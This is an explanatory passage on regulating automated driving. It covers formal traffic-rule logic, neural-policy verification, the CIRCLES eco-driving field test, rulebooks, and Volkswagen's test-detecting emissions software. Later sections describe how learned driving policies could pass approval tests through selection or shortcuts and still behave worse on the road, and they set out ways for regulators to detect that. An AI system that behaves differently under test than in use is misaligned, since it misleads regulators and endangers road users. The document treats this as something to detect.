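Instead of a penalty for breaking a traffic rule, a tester can write the rule as a formula and let a computer check whether a drive satisfied it. Temporal logic is suited to this because it adds words about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", to the ordinary "and", "or" and "if". Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, used it to translate German rules for dual carriageways. Their method can be followed on the safe-distance rule, which requires a driver behind another vehicle to keep enough distance to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly brakes:

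1. Separate the condition from the duty. The condition is that another vehicle is directly ahead, and the duty is to keep a safe distance.
2. Look for exceptions and add their opposites to the condition. The text of this rule lists none.
3. Write the result in the form "always (condition implies duty)".
4. Define every term so that a computer can calculate it.

With □ for "always" and ⇒ for "implies", and with the terms that *SanDRA* (2025) uses for the same rule, the translation is:

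□( precedes(other, ego) ⇒ keeps_safe_distance(ego, other) )

keeps_safe_distance(ego, other) is true exactly when Δs > d_safe(v, v_other)

"Ego" is the car under test, Δs is the gap, and d_safe depends on both speeds and on the car's reaction time. One way to calculate d_safe is the distance equation from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. At 20 m/s, with the first set of parameters in the earlier table, d_safe is 56.5 metres. If the gap drops to 50 metres for even a tenth of a second, the formula is false for the whole trip.

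The formula sets a hard limit that is stricter than the law, because it drops the German rule's qualifier "as a rule". It also becomes false whenever another driver cuts in, although the car has done nothing wrong. A fair version would make an exception just after a cut-in, and someone would have to decide how many seconds the exception lasts.

Esterle and colleagues had the same difficulty with other rules. Drivers may leave the right-hand lane in dense traffic, but no official figure defines "dense" for an automated car. An overtaking driver must go "substantially" faster than the other vehicle. Courts have taken this to mean 10 km/h faster for lorries, and the researchers used the same figure for cars. Two of the rules conflict. Traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, yet drivers must let others in alternately where a lane ends, and the law doesn't state which rule takes priority.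 People settle this with a glance or a gesture, but a computer that has to satisfy both formulas may have no action that does so.

Their rules don't cover pedestrians, cyclists or limited visibility, so they don't cover the case of the parked van. A formula for that case is easy to write: always, if a parked vehicle hides the kerb ahead, then v ≤ v_max. In the earlier calculation, v_max was about 31 mph for a child who walks and 8 mph for one who runs. The logic makes the rule precise but doesn't determine which of those speeds to use.

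Related languages such as signal temporal logic also measure by how much a drive met or broke a rule. For the safe distance, this could be the smallest value of Δs − d_safe during the trip, which was −6.5 metres in the example above and might be +10 metres for a more careful car. An authority could track this margin from one software version to the next. The formula applies to only one trip at a time, so it can't express a tendency across trips.

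### What a proof about a neural policy covers

Researchers can check a formula on recorded drives, but they need a proof to know that a policy will always satisfy it. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes software that takes a trained policy and a safety property and either finds a counterexample or shows that none exists within a stated range of conditions.

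The basic technique is to pass a whole range of inputs through the network at once. For example, a toy network might have one input x between 0 and 2. One unit calculates max(0, x), another calculates max(0, x − 1), and the output is the first minus the second. The technique considers the units separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −1 and 2. That range is correct but too wide, because the second unit is large only when the first is too, and the output actually stays between 0 and 1. If safety requires the output never to be negative, the network is safe, but this calculation can't prove it. Better methods give tighter ranges but need more computation, and a driving network has far more units than this example.

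Each action a car takes also changes what it meets next. According to the survey, a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors add up. A closed-loop proof therefore has to calculate every state the car could reach after each step and show that none is a collision. The calculated range of states is wider than the true range, and the excess grows at each step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on a drug-delivery controller, explains that such tools can therefore cover only a limited period.

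It also describes a way around the time limit. Engineers first prove that any controller that stays within certain bounds is safe forever, much as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does for following distance. They then only have to prove that the network's output stays within those bounds for every permitted input, without tracking the car's motion over time. Researchers have demonstrated this on collision avoidance for aircraft. The same approach looks feasible for a car-following policy whose only inputs are gap and speeds, like the one trained on highD.

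Proving that a policy is safe is much harder when it drives from camera images. A proof needs an exact description of the inputs it covers, and nobody can list every image that shows a child half hidden by a van. Engineers can prove that small changes in the pixels of one picture don't alter the braking, but that proof doesn't cover a different child in a different coat, which changes the pixels much more. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most published systems offer better test results rather than formal guarantees.

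Statistical testing can handle such policies because it treats them as a black box. By the same arithmetic as for fleet mileage, 3,000 randomly chosen simulated drives without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. This bound holds only for drives like those in the simulator. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (2026) makes the general point that the conclusions depend strongly on how representative the sampled conditions are. If no child ever steps out from behind a van in the simulator, the 3,000 drives don't test how the car would respond to one.

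## Energy-saving controllers in traffic: the CIRCLES road test and eco-driving studies

The policies in those experiments had to stay within a safety limit, and any energy saving was a side effect. Other researchers have trained controllers mainly to save fuel, and in November 2022 one group tested theirs in 100 cars on a busy motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. This work gives some idea of whether a car that learns to save energy also learns to drive defensively.

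### How driving style changes energy use

Stopping an 1,800 kg car from 14 m/s (about 31 mph) removes ½ × 1,800 × 14² ≈ 176,000 joules of kinetic energy, or 0.05 kWh. A petrol car turns this energy into heat and must burn more fuel to regain speed. An electric car recovers part of it by running its motor as a generator. If it recovers 60% (an assumed figure), each stop still loses about 0.02 kWh.

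*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula that MOVES, the US Environmental Protection Agency's emissions model, uses to calculate the power a vehicle needs. With its values for a petrol car of about 1,480 kg on a flat road, holding 14 m/s takes about 4 kW, while accelerating at 1.5 m/s² at that speed takes about 35 kW. The energy lost in one stop from 14 m/s would carry the car more than half a kilometre at that speed. Speed also affects energy use when nobody brakes, because air resistance grows with the square of speed. By the same formula, driving at a steady 25 m/s instead of 30 m/s cuts the energy needed per kilometre by 22%.

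In heavy traffic, much of the wasted energy comes from stop-and-go waves. One driver brakes a little, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and further back somebody has to stop. The wave travels backwards along the road, so drivers often stop with no visible cause. In one of Ji and colleagues' reconstructed trips, the vehicle met eight of these waves in less than four miles. A car with a long gap in front can keep rolling while the gap shrinks, so the drivers behind it also brake less.

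### The 100 cars near Nashville

The CIRCLES consortium consists of Vanderbilt, Temple and Rutgers-Camden universities and the University of California, Berkeley. It ran its test in coordination with Nissan and the Tennessee transport department from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. The cars drove on Interstate 24 in the morning rush hour. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) notes that they had level 2 automation, which is a form of driver assistance. The software controlled only speed, not steering.

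The consortium aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). The US Department of Energy's project record, *CIRCLES*, lists the controlled cars' share of local traffic as upwards of 2%. At 2%, each controlled car would have to improve the driving of 49 others.

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a design with two layers. A central server estimated traffic speeds along the road by combining reports that the cars sent every second with commercial traffic data that arrived about three minutes late. It then sent each car a target speed. Software in each car adjusted its driving based on the target and the vehicle ahead. In the Toyotas, this software requested an acceleration directly. In the Nissans and Cadillacs, it could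 only change the speed and gap settings of the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or a set distance from the vehicle ahead.

The team developed learned policies for both kinds of control, as Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, explain. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the details for a policy that requests accelerations. They trained it in a one-lane simulator:

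1. The car in front repeats a speed recording from Interstate 24.
2. The policy drives the next car. Its inputs include the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and the target speeds for the next kilometre.
3. Behind it come 24 simulated human drivers, whose reactions turn small disturbances into waves at speeds below 18 m/s.
4. The software scores the result and adjusts the policy.

The score is a sum of four penalties:

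reward = −0.06 × (average energy use of the 25 cars) − 0.02 × (acceleration)² − 0.6 if the gap is outside a permitted range − 0.005 × (time gap)

The first term also covers the cars behind, so the policy can use a little more energy itself if they save more than that. The gap terms are there because the policy could otherwise save energy by stopping or falling far behind. These are fixed penalties of the kind that failed at the parked van. For example, the penalty is 0.6 points for leaving the permitted range and 0.18 for braking at 3 m/s².

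### The safety layer

Lichtlé and colleagues left collision prevention to a failsafe that overrides the policy. The failsafe calculates the time to collision as if the car were going about 13% plus 1 m/s faster than it is, and brakes at 3 m/s² when the result falls to six seconds. The reward doesn't count collisions, but it penalizes the policy whenever the failsafe acts, so the policy learns to avoid triggering it.

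When both cars are doing 30 m/s, the failsafe keeps them at least 30 metres apart, the same one-second headway as in the highD experiment. If the car in front then brakes harder than 3.75 m/s², the failsafe alone can't prevent a crash, because it never brakes harder than 3 m/s². The team added a further safety layer before putting the controller into real cars, and the human driver could still brake. The Nissans and Cadillacs also kept the manufacturer's cruise control.

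Before the test, the team simulated 12 versions of the in-car software with two versions of the speed planner and compared them on fuel economy, average speed and the number of vehicles that got through. None of these is a measure of safety, though the team also used a simulator to assess that. Lee and colleagues say their modular design let them choose a controller for the next test using data less than 24 hours old. This suits an experiment with a driver in every car, but an authority could hardly approve software that might change overnight.

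### What the test measured and what it left open

A line of 276 cameras recorded traffic on 4.2 miles of the road. Researchers can reconstruct each vehicle's movement from the recordings, but they have to use models to calculate its fuel use from speed, acceleration and gradient. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* notes that the project's results depend heavily on these models and describes checking them against real vehicles on laboratory rollers. Lee and colleagues report that the models came within 4% of a more detailed simulation on flat roads. A model's errors cancel in a comparison if they are the same percentage for every kind of driving, but not if they are larger for jerky driving than for smooth driving.

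In simulation, Lichtlé and colleagues' policy controlled 4% of 200 vehicles, some of which changed lanes. On the recording with the most stop-and-go driving, the vehicles travelled 15.4% further per gallon, or used 13.3% less fuel per mile, but about 5% fewer vehicles got through. On a recording of mostly free-flowing traffic, distance per gallon rose by only 6.1%.

Ji and colleagues, summarising earlier work, credit the learned controllers with cutting carbon dioxide by 12–16% in the road test. Their own study gives a reason to treat this figure cautiously. They reconstructed more than 500,000 trips made on the same road over nine weeks of weekday mornings in 2024. For each trip, a program calculated the smoothest drive that took the same time, never overtook the original and never fell more than 0.1 miles behind it. These calculated drives reduced carbon dioxide from passenger cars by an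 average of 9.8% to 14.1%, depending on the lane, which is slightly below the range credited to the road test.

The road test's saving of 12–16% is easier to believe for cars close behind a controlled one than for the whole road. If it applied to all traffic, controlling about 2% of the vehicles would have saved as much energy as smoothing nearly every car's driving with hindsight. The two estimates use different energy models and different days, so they don't directly contradict each other.

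Researchers cannot observe the same mornings without the controlled cars, so they have to compare them with other mornings, or compare vehicles near a controlled car with those further away. Either comparison can mislead. In Ji and colleagues' data, the possible saving ranged from about 2.5% on a day when a crash or breakdown closed several lanes to about 17.5% on the best day. Five mornings are too few to average out such differences, so the consortium's 10% target for traffic as a whole remains unproven.

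The test could show even less about safety. If each car had driven 100 miles every morning (an assumed figure), the cars would have covered 50,000 miles that week, far short of the 222 million needed to compare death rates.

### Arriving as the light turns green

Eco-driving at traffic lights saves energy by avoiding stops. Suppose a car doing 14 m/s is 200 metres from a red light that will turn green in 20 seconds. If it holds its speed, it arrives after about 14 seconds and has to stop. If it slows to 10 m/s immediately, it arrives as the light changes. Getting back to 14 m/s then takes 86 kJ, compared with 176 kJ from a standstill. The car has to know or predict when the light will change, and the drivers behind have to tolerate it slowing for no visible reason.

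Jayawardana and Wu (2022), in *Learning Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections*, used reinforcement learning to train eco-driving policies. When every vehicle in the simulation was automated and connected, fuel use fell by as much as 18% and carbon dioxide by as much as 25%, while average speed rose by 20%. With a quarter of the vehicles automated, at least half of the fuel and emission savings remained. An engine's carbon dioxide emissions are nearly proportional to the fuel it burns, so the gap between 18% and 25% probably comes from how the study modelled the two. A regulator that limited either would also have to specify the model used to calculate it.

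*Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (2024) applies the idea to junctions with traffic lights in three US cities. It trains policies on many kinds of junction, then uses them at other junctions without further training. In simulation, 10% of vehicles driving this way deliver 25% to 50% of the emission savings of full adoption. If real drivers respond as the simulated ones do, the approach would be useful long before most cars are automated.

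The study also found eco-driving as safe as conventional driving, based on surrogate measures (indirect signs of danger, such as how close vehicles come to colliding). But a simulator doesn't account for impatient drivers swerving around a car that is coasting towards a red light unless someone has programmed that behaviour.

### Where saving energy and driving defensively agree

A driver who looks far ahead can slow down gently, which saves energy and leaves more time to react if something goes wrong. In *Energy and flow effects of optimal automated driving in mixed traffic*, Ard, Guo and colleagues tested this with real petrol and electric cars on a track, surrounded by virtual traffic. Cars running their car-following software, which anticipates the traffic ahead, used less energy without sacrificing safety or traffic flow.

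Longer gaps also help with both. Ji and colleagues found that letting a car fall just 32 metres further behind could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 6% to 11%, at least half of what it could save by falling up to half a mile behind. At 15 m/s, 32 metres adds about two seconds to the gap, which gives the car more time to brake. Lorries could cut emissions the most, by about 26% to 32% at 0.1 miles.

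An energy objective doesn't guarantee longer gaps, though. Driving close behind a lorry reduces air resistance, and a policy could learn to do this to save fuel if its energy model included the effect. The CIRCLES energy models use only speed, acceleration and gradient, so the project's policies could not learn to save fuel this way.

### Where they conflict

Ji and colleagues describe earlier field experiments in which other drivers moved into the long gaps and impatient ones followed too closely. Each cut-in shortens the gap, and the car has to slow down to restore it. When Lichtlé and colleagues allowed lane changes in their simulation, the gain in distance per gallon on one recording fell from 17.1% to 8.4%. The simulator adjusted each cut-in to keep it safe, so the experiment shows how cut-ins affect fuel use, but not how dangerous they are.

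Leaving a long gap can also worsen traffic waves in neighbouring lanes. In *Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts*, Kreidieh, Fu and Bayen (2022) trained policies to imitate a hand-written controller on a simulated mile of motorway in Los Angeles. In one version, the controller never demonstrated how to close a gap that was too long. The policies learned to leave large gaps whenever they could, and the waves in the neighbouring lanes became worse. An inspector who measured only the automated cars and the vehicles directly behind them could have missed this fault. After the researchers corrected it, distance per gallon rose by 15% with 5% of vehicles automated, and throughput fell by only about 2%.

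The conflict is most obvious where the law requires a stop. Timing the approach to a green light avoids an unnecessary stop, but at a stop sign the driver has to stop even if nobody is coming. Under an energy objective, avoiding either stop counts as the same saving of 176 kJ. Rolling over the line at 3 m/s saves only about 8 kJ, less than 5% of that, but without a constraint the objective still favours rolling.

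### Ranking the rules

One way to prevent such trades is to rank the rules instead of adding up scores. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes the method, which the self-driving company nuTonomy used to specify how its cars should behave. It also presents rulebooks as precise enough for regulation.

A rulebook, as defined in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), is a set of rules ordered by priority, though two rules can rank equally or have their order left open. Each rule assigns a violation score to a possible drive, called a trajectory, and the score is zero if the trajectory follows the rule. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares two trajectories by their scores on the highest-ranking rule that either breaks, and moves down to the next rule if those scores are equal.

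Suppose the 1,800 kg car approaches the parked van at 14 m/s, with a stop sign further along the street. The rulebook has three rules, in this order:

1. Pass the van no faster than 3.5 m/s, the earlier limit for a child who runs. The score is the excess speed.
2. Stop fully at the sign. The score is the speed at the line.
3. Avoid losing energy. The score is the kinetic energy that the car loses when it slows down.

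| Trajectory | Rule 1 (m/s) | Rule 2 (m/s) | Rule 3 (kWh) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes the van at 14 m/s, then stops at the sign | 10.5 | 0 | 0.049 | 3 |
| B: passes at 3.5 m/s, speeds up to 8, rolls over the line at 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.060 | 2 |
| C: passes at 3.5 m/s, speeds up to 8, then stops at the sign | 0 | 0 | 0.062 | 1 |

This ranking is the reverse of the ranking by energy use. A would still come last if it used no energy, because rule 1 decides the comparison before energy is considered. Under the Lagrangian method, by contrast, a large enough energy saving can outweigh some violations, as long as their average stays within the limit. Energy does affect the ranking among trajectories that keep both higher rules. For example, a car that sped back up to 14 m/s between the van and the sign would lose 0.095 kWh and rank just below C.

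The top rule needs a point at which the car has done enough. If rule 1 were "pass the van as slowly as possible", the car would slow to a crawl for even the smallest gain in safety, and energy use would almost never affect its choice.

How to rank the priorities below safety is debatable. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark built on rulebooks, varies its priorities with the driving context and presents its orderings as reference baselines. In dense traffic, for instance, hesitating can confuse other drivers, so predictability may deserve a higher rank. A regulator could fix safety and traffic law at the top and let developers decide how to rank comfort against energy.

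### What a regulator could require

A regulator could compare the car's energy use per kilometre with that of a reference driver:

excess energy = (E_car − E_reference) / E_reference × 100%

*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) uses the same formula to compare the fuel use of commercial adaptive cruise control with that of human drivers. The human figures come from an experiment with 25 vehicles in Hefei, China, in conditions ranging from smooth driving to repeated stop-and-go. The comparison totals the fuel used by all 24 vehicles behind the leader. A regulator should likewise count the fuel used by following vehicles, because a car can save fuel itself while forcing the cars behind it to brake.

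The reference driver would need to drive in the same traffic as the car being tested. *E-CoDrive* (2026) simulates an automated electric car on three maps, and the car used the least energy on free-flowing roads. It used more with 10, 25 or 50 vehicles around it, although on two of the maps it used slightly less with 50 than with 25. A car tested at dawn could therefore score better than a more efficient one tested in the rush hour. The authority would also have to set a fixed journey time, as Ji and colleagues did, or a car could pass the test by driving very slowly. It should also disqualify any drive on which the car broke its safety margin.

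The choice of reference driver matters as much here as in UN Regulation No. 157. Average drivers cause stop-and-go waves, so matching them would be an easy target. A smoother simulated driver would be a harder one, but the regulator would have to show that real cars can match it when other drivers cut in.

A limit on harsh acceleration is easier to check, since a recorder in the car can count each event. In Kreidieh and colleagues' simulation, the 15% gain in distance per gallon came with a 60% fall in the typical size of accelerations. The limit should apply only to speeding up, because if harsh braking also counted against the developer, the developer would have a reason to train the car not to brake hard, even for a child. The limit would also fail to detect a car that uses 28% more energy per kilometre because it cruises smoothly at 30 m/s instead of 25.

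Fleet reporting would suit a requirement about how an AI driver tends to drive. The developer would report energy use per kilometre for each type of road, traffic level and software version, and the authority would look for a rise after an update. Individual trips vary with the weather, hills and passengers, but much of that variation averages out over a large fleet. The authority would get the figures only after the cars were on the road, but that delay matters less for wasted energy than for injuries.

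Neither UN Regulation No. 157 nor WP.29/1182 lets an authority fail a car for driving wastefully, although some national laws may. An emission test that prescribes the speed at every moment can't show whether the driving software wastes energy, because the software doesn't control the speed during the test.

### Extra travel and onboard computers

A limit on energy use per kilometre doesn't account for how far the car travels. If automation cuts energy use per kilometre by 10% but people travel 20% further because they can rest or work on the way, total use rises by 8%. A driverless taxi also covers some distance empty, so it could meet a strict limit and still use more energy per passenger than the car it replaced. Measuring energy per passenger-kilometre would reveal this for taxis. For private cars, the authority would also need to know the total distance, and a rule on driving behaviour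 can't do much about people who choose to travel more.

A per-kilometre limit can also leave out the energy used by the driving computers and sensors, depending on where the authority measures. The models used for CIRCLES calculate fuel from the car's movement, so the computer's power use wouldn't change the result. If the equipment draws 1 kW (an assumed figure) in an electric car averaging 50 km/h, it adds 0.02 kWh per kilometre. To offset this, the car would have to avoid about one full stop from 14 m/s in every kilometre. Measuring at the battery or fuel tank would include this energy, provided the authority also counted what the computers used while the car was parked.

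## Volkswagen's emissions cheating and the rules on vehicle software

A limit on energy use or safety margins achieves little if the car keeps to it only during the official test. The Volkswagen group sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States that met emissions limits only during testing, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Their software used no machine learning, but the case shows step by step how software can pass a test and then behave differently on the road, because the company later signed a detailed statement of facts and outside researchers analysed the code.

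### How the engine software recognised the test

The United States lets manufacturers certify the safety of their own vehicles, but it requires approval for emissions before sale. The manufacturer submits laboratory results to the EPA, which issues a certificate. In the laboratory, the car follows a published speed profile on a dynamometer, rollers that let its wheels turn while it stays in place. The main American profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11 miles.

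In 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. According to the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the company, their supervisors did not believe the engine could meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) and still attract enough buyers. Cleaning the exhaust used more fuel and produced more soot, which wore out the soot filter. Larger engines needed a urea solution, and injecting less of it allowed a smaller tank and a bigger boot.

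The engineers therefore gave the car two modes. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed how the software chose between them:

1. When the engine starts, the software checks the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If they fall within wide ranges, it assumes that a test may be under way and keeps the exhaust clean.
2. It tracks how far the car has travelled at each moment and compares this with pairs of curves, most of which bracket a known test profile.
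3. Once the car has strayed outside every pair at least once, no known test fits. The software switches to road mode and the engine emits more NOx.
4. Some later versions also check the steering wheel, which nobody turns on the rollers. For three of the ten profiles, turning it more than 20 degrees for over a second rules out a test.

If the software could not determine whether a car was being tested, it kept the exhaust clean, so the car was unlikely to fail a test by mistake. But in 2012 parts of the exhaust system began to break, and the engineers suspected that cars were spending too long in test mode on the road. They activated the steering check to detect tests more precisely. Volkswagen installed it during routine maintenance in cars that customers already owned, and its employees told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

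Contag and colleagues found that Bosch, which made the engine controller, had apparently written the code, and that carmakers switched it on by setting constants. They searched 926 copies of controller software and found a potential defeat device of this type in 406.

### How road measurements exposed it

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them over five routes in California. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, also tested two of the cars in its laboratory.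 The emissions limit for NOx was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Laboratory result (g/km) | Road result, as a multiple of the limit | Road result, as a multiple of the car's own laboratory result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 | 15 to 35 | about 30 to 70 |
| B | 0.016 | 5 to 20 | about 13 to 54 |
| C | not reported | 1 or less, but about 10 on hilly rural roads | – |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that cars A and B were Volkswagens. The road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less, so the starting conditions favoured the cars. Car C, from another manufacturer, mostly met the limit, so the routes were not too demanding for a diesel. The sample was small, and Thompson and colleagues confine their conclusions to the three cars they tested.

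Car B also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below the limit on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so the car could have passed a single road test on a flat motorway.

The measurements did not show what caused the gap between road and laboratory emissions. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and gave CARB false explanations, including driving patterns and technical faults. The regulators kept asking, then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the test rollers. The company admitted to the defeat device on 3 September. According to the EPA, emissions reached up to 40 times the standard in the 2.0-litre cars and up to nine times in the 3.0-litre cars.

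The regulators had waited about 17 months for Volkswagen to tell the truth. Their strongest leverage was that Volkswagen needed a new certificate for every model year. An authority that approves a driving system once, with no expiry date, would have less leverage.

### The ban, road tests and checks on cars in use

American law already banned defeat devices. It defines a defeat device as a design element that makes emission control less effective in conditions reasonably expected in normal use. The law allows exceptions, for example when the official test substantially includes those conditions or the engine needs protection from damage. Manufacturers must also disclose and justify every element that senses something like speed or temperature to adjust the emission controls.

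The ban did not prevent the fraud, and large fines deter cheating only if companies expect to be caught. Volkswagen was not the first to break the ban. Contag and colleagues recount that General Motors paid an $11 million fine over Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 that polluted more with the air conditioning on, which official tests left off. Volkswagen paid $2.8 billion in criminal fines and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of about $11 billion for customers and a fund to offset the pollution.

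Road tests make that more likely, because traffic and hills don't follow a published curve. ICCT (2014) combined road measurements of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips. Most of the European data came from members of a European Commission working group that was already preparing to add road tests to type approval, which the EU has since done. Kirill Levchenko, who helped analyse Volkswagen's code, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* that dynamometer testing is "just not enough anymore".

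Authorities can also check cars after sale. A week after its public notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced it would screen for defeat devices as part of its routine oversight. The page for ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes seven steps of vehicle testing that governments and outsiders can use to look for suspicious changes in emission control without reading the code.

### A gap that nobody intended

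A car can pollute more on the road than in the laboratory even if its software isn't written to detect a test. Dawid (2017), in *Inadequate Diesel Vehicle Testing Results in 38,000 Global Fatalities Annually*, reports on a study in which diesel NOx emissions were about 50% above the test limits, an excess attributed to weak tests. Engineers who design an engine for the test conditions have little reason to make it clean in other conditions.

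With a learned policy, the same thing can happen through ordinary development, without anyone cheating. Suppose an authority publishes 50 scenarios, and a developer trains 20 versions of a policy. Each version handles 95% of such scenarios correctly, and its failures are independent. A single version has only an 8% chance of passing all 50, but there is an 80% chance that at least one of the 20 will, and the developer submits that one. Its perfect score is a result of selection, and on the street it still fails one scenario in 20. If the authority tested it on 50 new scenarios, it would have an 8% chance of passing them all.

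Training can also teach a shortcut. If every hidden child in the simulator stands behind a white van, the policy may learn to slow down only for white vans. It would then pass a test that uses a white van, even though it would still drive fast past a blue one.

*Fail2Drive (2026)* looked for such weaknesses in the CARLA simulator by pairing familiar scenarios with altered versions. It found widespread overfitting (learning the details of the training cases instead of the general task) and shortcut learning across seven recent driving models. The pairing isolates the effect of each change better than comparing two unrelated sets of routes would. However, CARLA's scenes are only roughly realistic, so the size of a performance gap in the simulator doesn't predict its size on a street.

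Some methods seem to reduce the problem. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) added a correcting module to existing driving policies and tested them on scenes used in training, ordinary new scenes and dangerous new ones. The adapted policies still performed best of those compared on new scenes, and the researchers call them "quite robust". However, the method's own developers obtained this result in a simulator. Neither study compared a production car's results in an approval test with its driving afterwards, the comparison that revealed Volkswagen's cheating.

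### Detecting cycle beating in a learned driver

FIA Region I demands that "detection of illegal cycle beating by AI software shall be possible." Contag and colleagues explain "cycle beating" as intentionally changing a vehicle's behaviour during the test cycle. If the rule requires intent, it would not cover a policy that was unintentionally tuned too closely to the test, even though the child behind the van would be in the same danger.

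The legal definition of a defeat device fits learned driving only partly. It depends on how the car behaves in normal use, so it can be applied to a black box. But to meet the disclosure duty, the manufacturer must list the elements that sense something in order to change the car's behaviour, and the weights of a learned policy have no such separate purposes. A regulator would do better to ban any unexplained difference between the car's behaviour in tests and on the road, whatever the cause.

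Reading the software would not reliably reveal such a gap. Contag and colleagues could search for Volkswagen's device automatically because it compared distance with stored curves, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the code. Their tool took less than two minutes on average to analyse a copy of the software. It was not designed to find the device in the Fiat 500X, which used a timer instead, and a learned policy may contain neither curves nor a timer. D'Argenio and Köhl survey formal methods for this kind of fraud, some of which examine the software's internals while others test its behaviour from the outside. Testing from the outside is more practical for a large neural network.

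An inspector could record how fast the car passes parked vans on the test track and on streets with the same view of the kerb. If speeds vary between passes with a standard deviation of 3 mph, and the inspector records 50 passes in each place, the two averages would rarely differ by more than 1.2 mph by chance. If the car averaged 15 mph on the track and 22 mph on the street, the developer would need to explain the difference. The inspector could then change one clue at a time, such as replacing the dummy or adding other traffic, to find out what the car was reacting to.

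Regulators have several ways to prevent or find a gap, and each leaves something uncovered:

| Defence | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed scenarios | A policy tuned to a published list | Software that recognises the track or the dummy |
| Random sampling from a published range | Tuning to particular cases, and how often the car fails across the range | Situations outside the range |
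| Road trials | A difference between track and street | Rare events, and faults that show only on other kinds of road |
| Field data | Rare failures and changes after an update | Failures that the manufacturer doesn't record or report |

Keeping test scenarios secret has two drawbacks. Contag and colleagues point out that regulators standardise and publish test conditions so that independent parties can repeat the tests fairly. A secret scenario also loses its value once the manufacturer has seen it. Random sampling avoids most of these problems. The authority publishes the range of scenarios, for example vans of any colour and children running at up to 3 m/s, and draws the actual cases on the day of the test. A developer can prepare only by making the car drive well across the whole range.

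Road trials need to cover varied conditions, because car B behaved well on flat motorway. They also work better for emissions, which a car produces all the time, than for collisions, which are rare, so the inspector should measure the margin on every pass.

Field data covers the most driving, but it usually comes from the company under investigation. Volkswagen's employees gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. An authority therefore needs either the raw records or its own measurements, and the West Virginia team showed that outsiders can make useful measurements cheaply. A camera on a public street could similarly measure how fast a fleet's vehicles pass parked vans.

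### What the cybersecurity and update rules check

These results apply only to the software that the authority tested. The Volkswagen update shows that the manufacturer itself can change that software during maintenance and falsely describe what the change does.

UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system, and No. 156 requires them to run a software update management system. *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software vendor itemis, explains that type approval requires both systems and that auditors nearly always examine them together. No. 156 entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021).

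The approval authority checks updates at two levels. The manufacturer first documents its update system, declares that it complies and demonstrates this to the authority. The authority then issues a certificate valid for at most three years, according to slides by Intecs Solutions (2021), an engineering company. After that, the authority assesses the individual vehicle type. The certificate therefore covers how the company handles updates in general, not how any particular version drives.

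According to GlobalAutoRegs, when experts asked WP.29 whether countries should recognise management-system certificates issued elsewhere, several delegations opposed automatic recognition. So although the 1958 agreement provides for mutual recognition of vehicle approvals, it doesn't settle whether every authority accepts the audits behind them.

Regulation No. 156 also introduced the RXSWIN, a software identification number. The manufacturer defines it to identify the software relevant to approval under a particular UN regulation, such as the one on steering. *Software update management systems according UNECE R156*, from the testing company UL, notes that an inspector can read the number from the vehicle to find a function's approval status. This partly meets the FIA's demand for lifetime checks on whether valid AI software is installed. But the number doesn't describe how the approved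 version drives, and an inspector would also need a digital fingerprint to check that the installed weights match that version.

The rules for the number are still changing. An August 2025 proposal to revise them reached formal review by WP.29 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025). In May 2026 the responsible task force was still discussing how the number should apply to components approved separately from the vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This could matter for learned systems if a carmaker buys its perception software as part of a supplier's component.

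### When retraining needs a new approval

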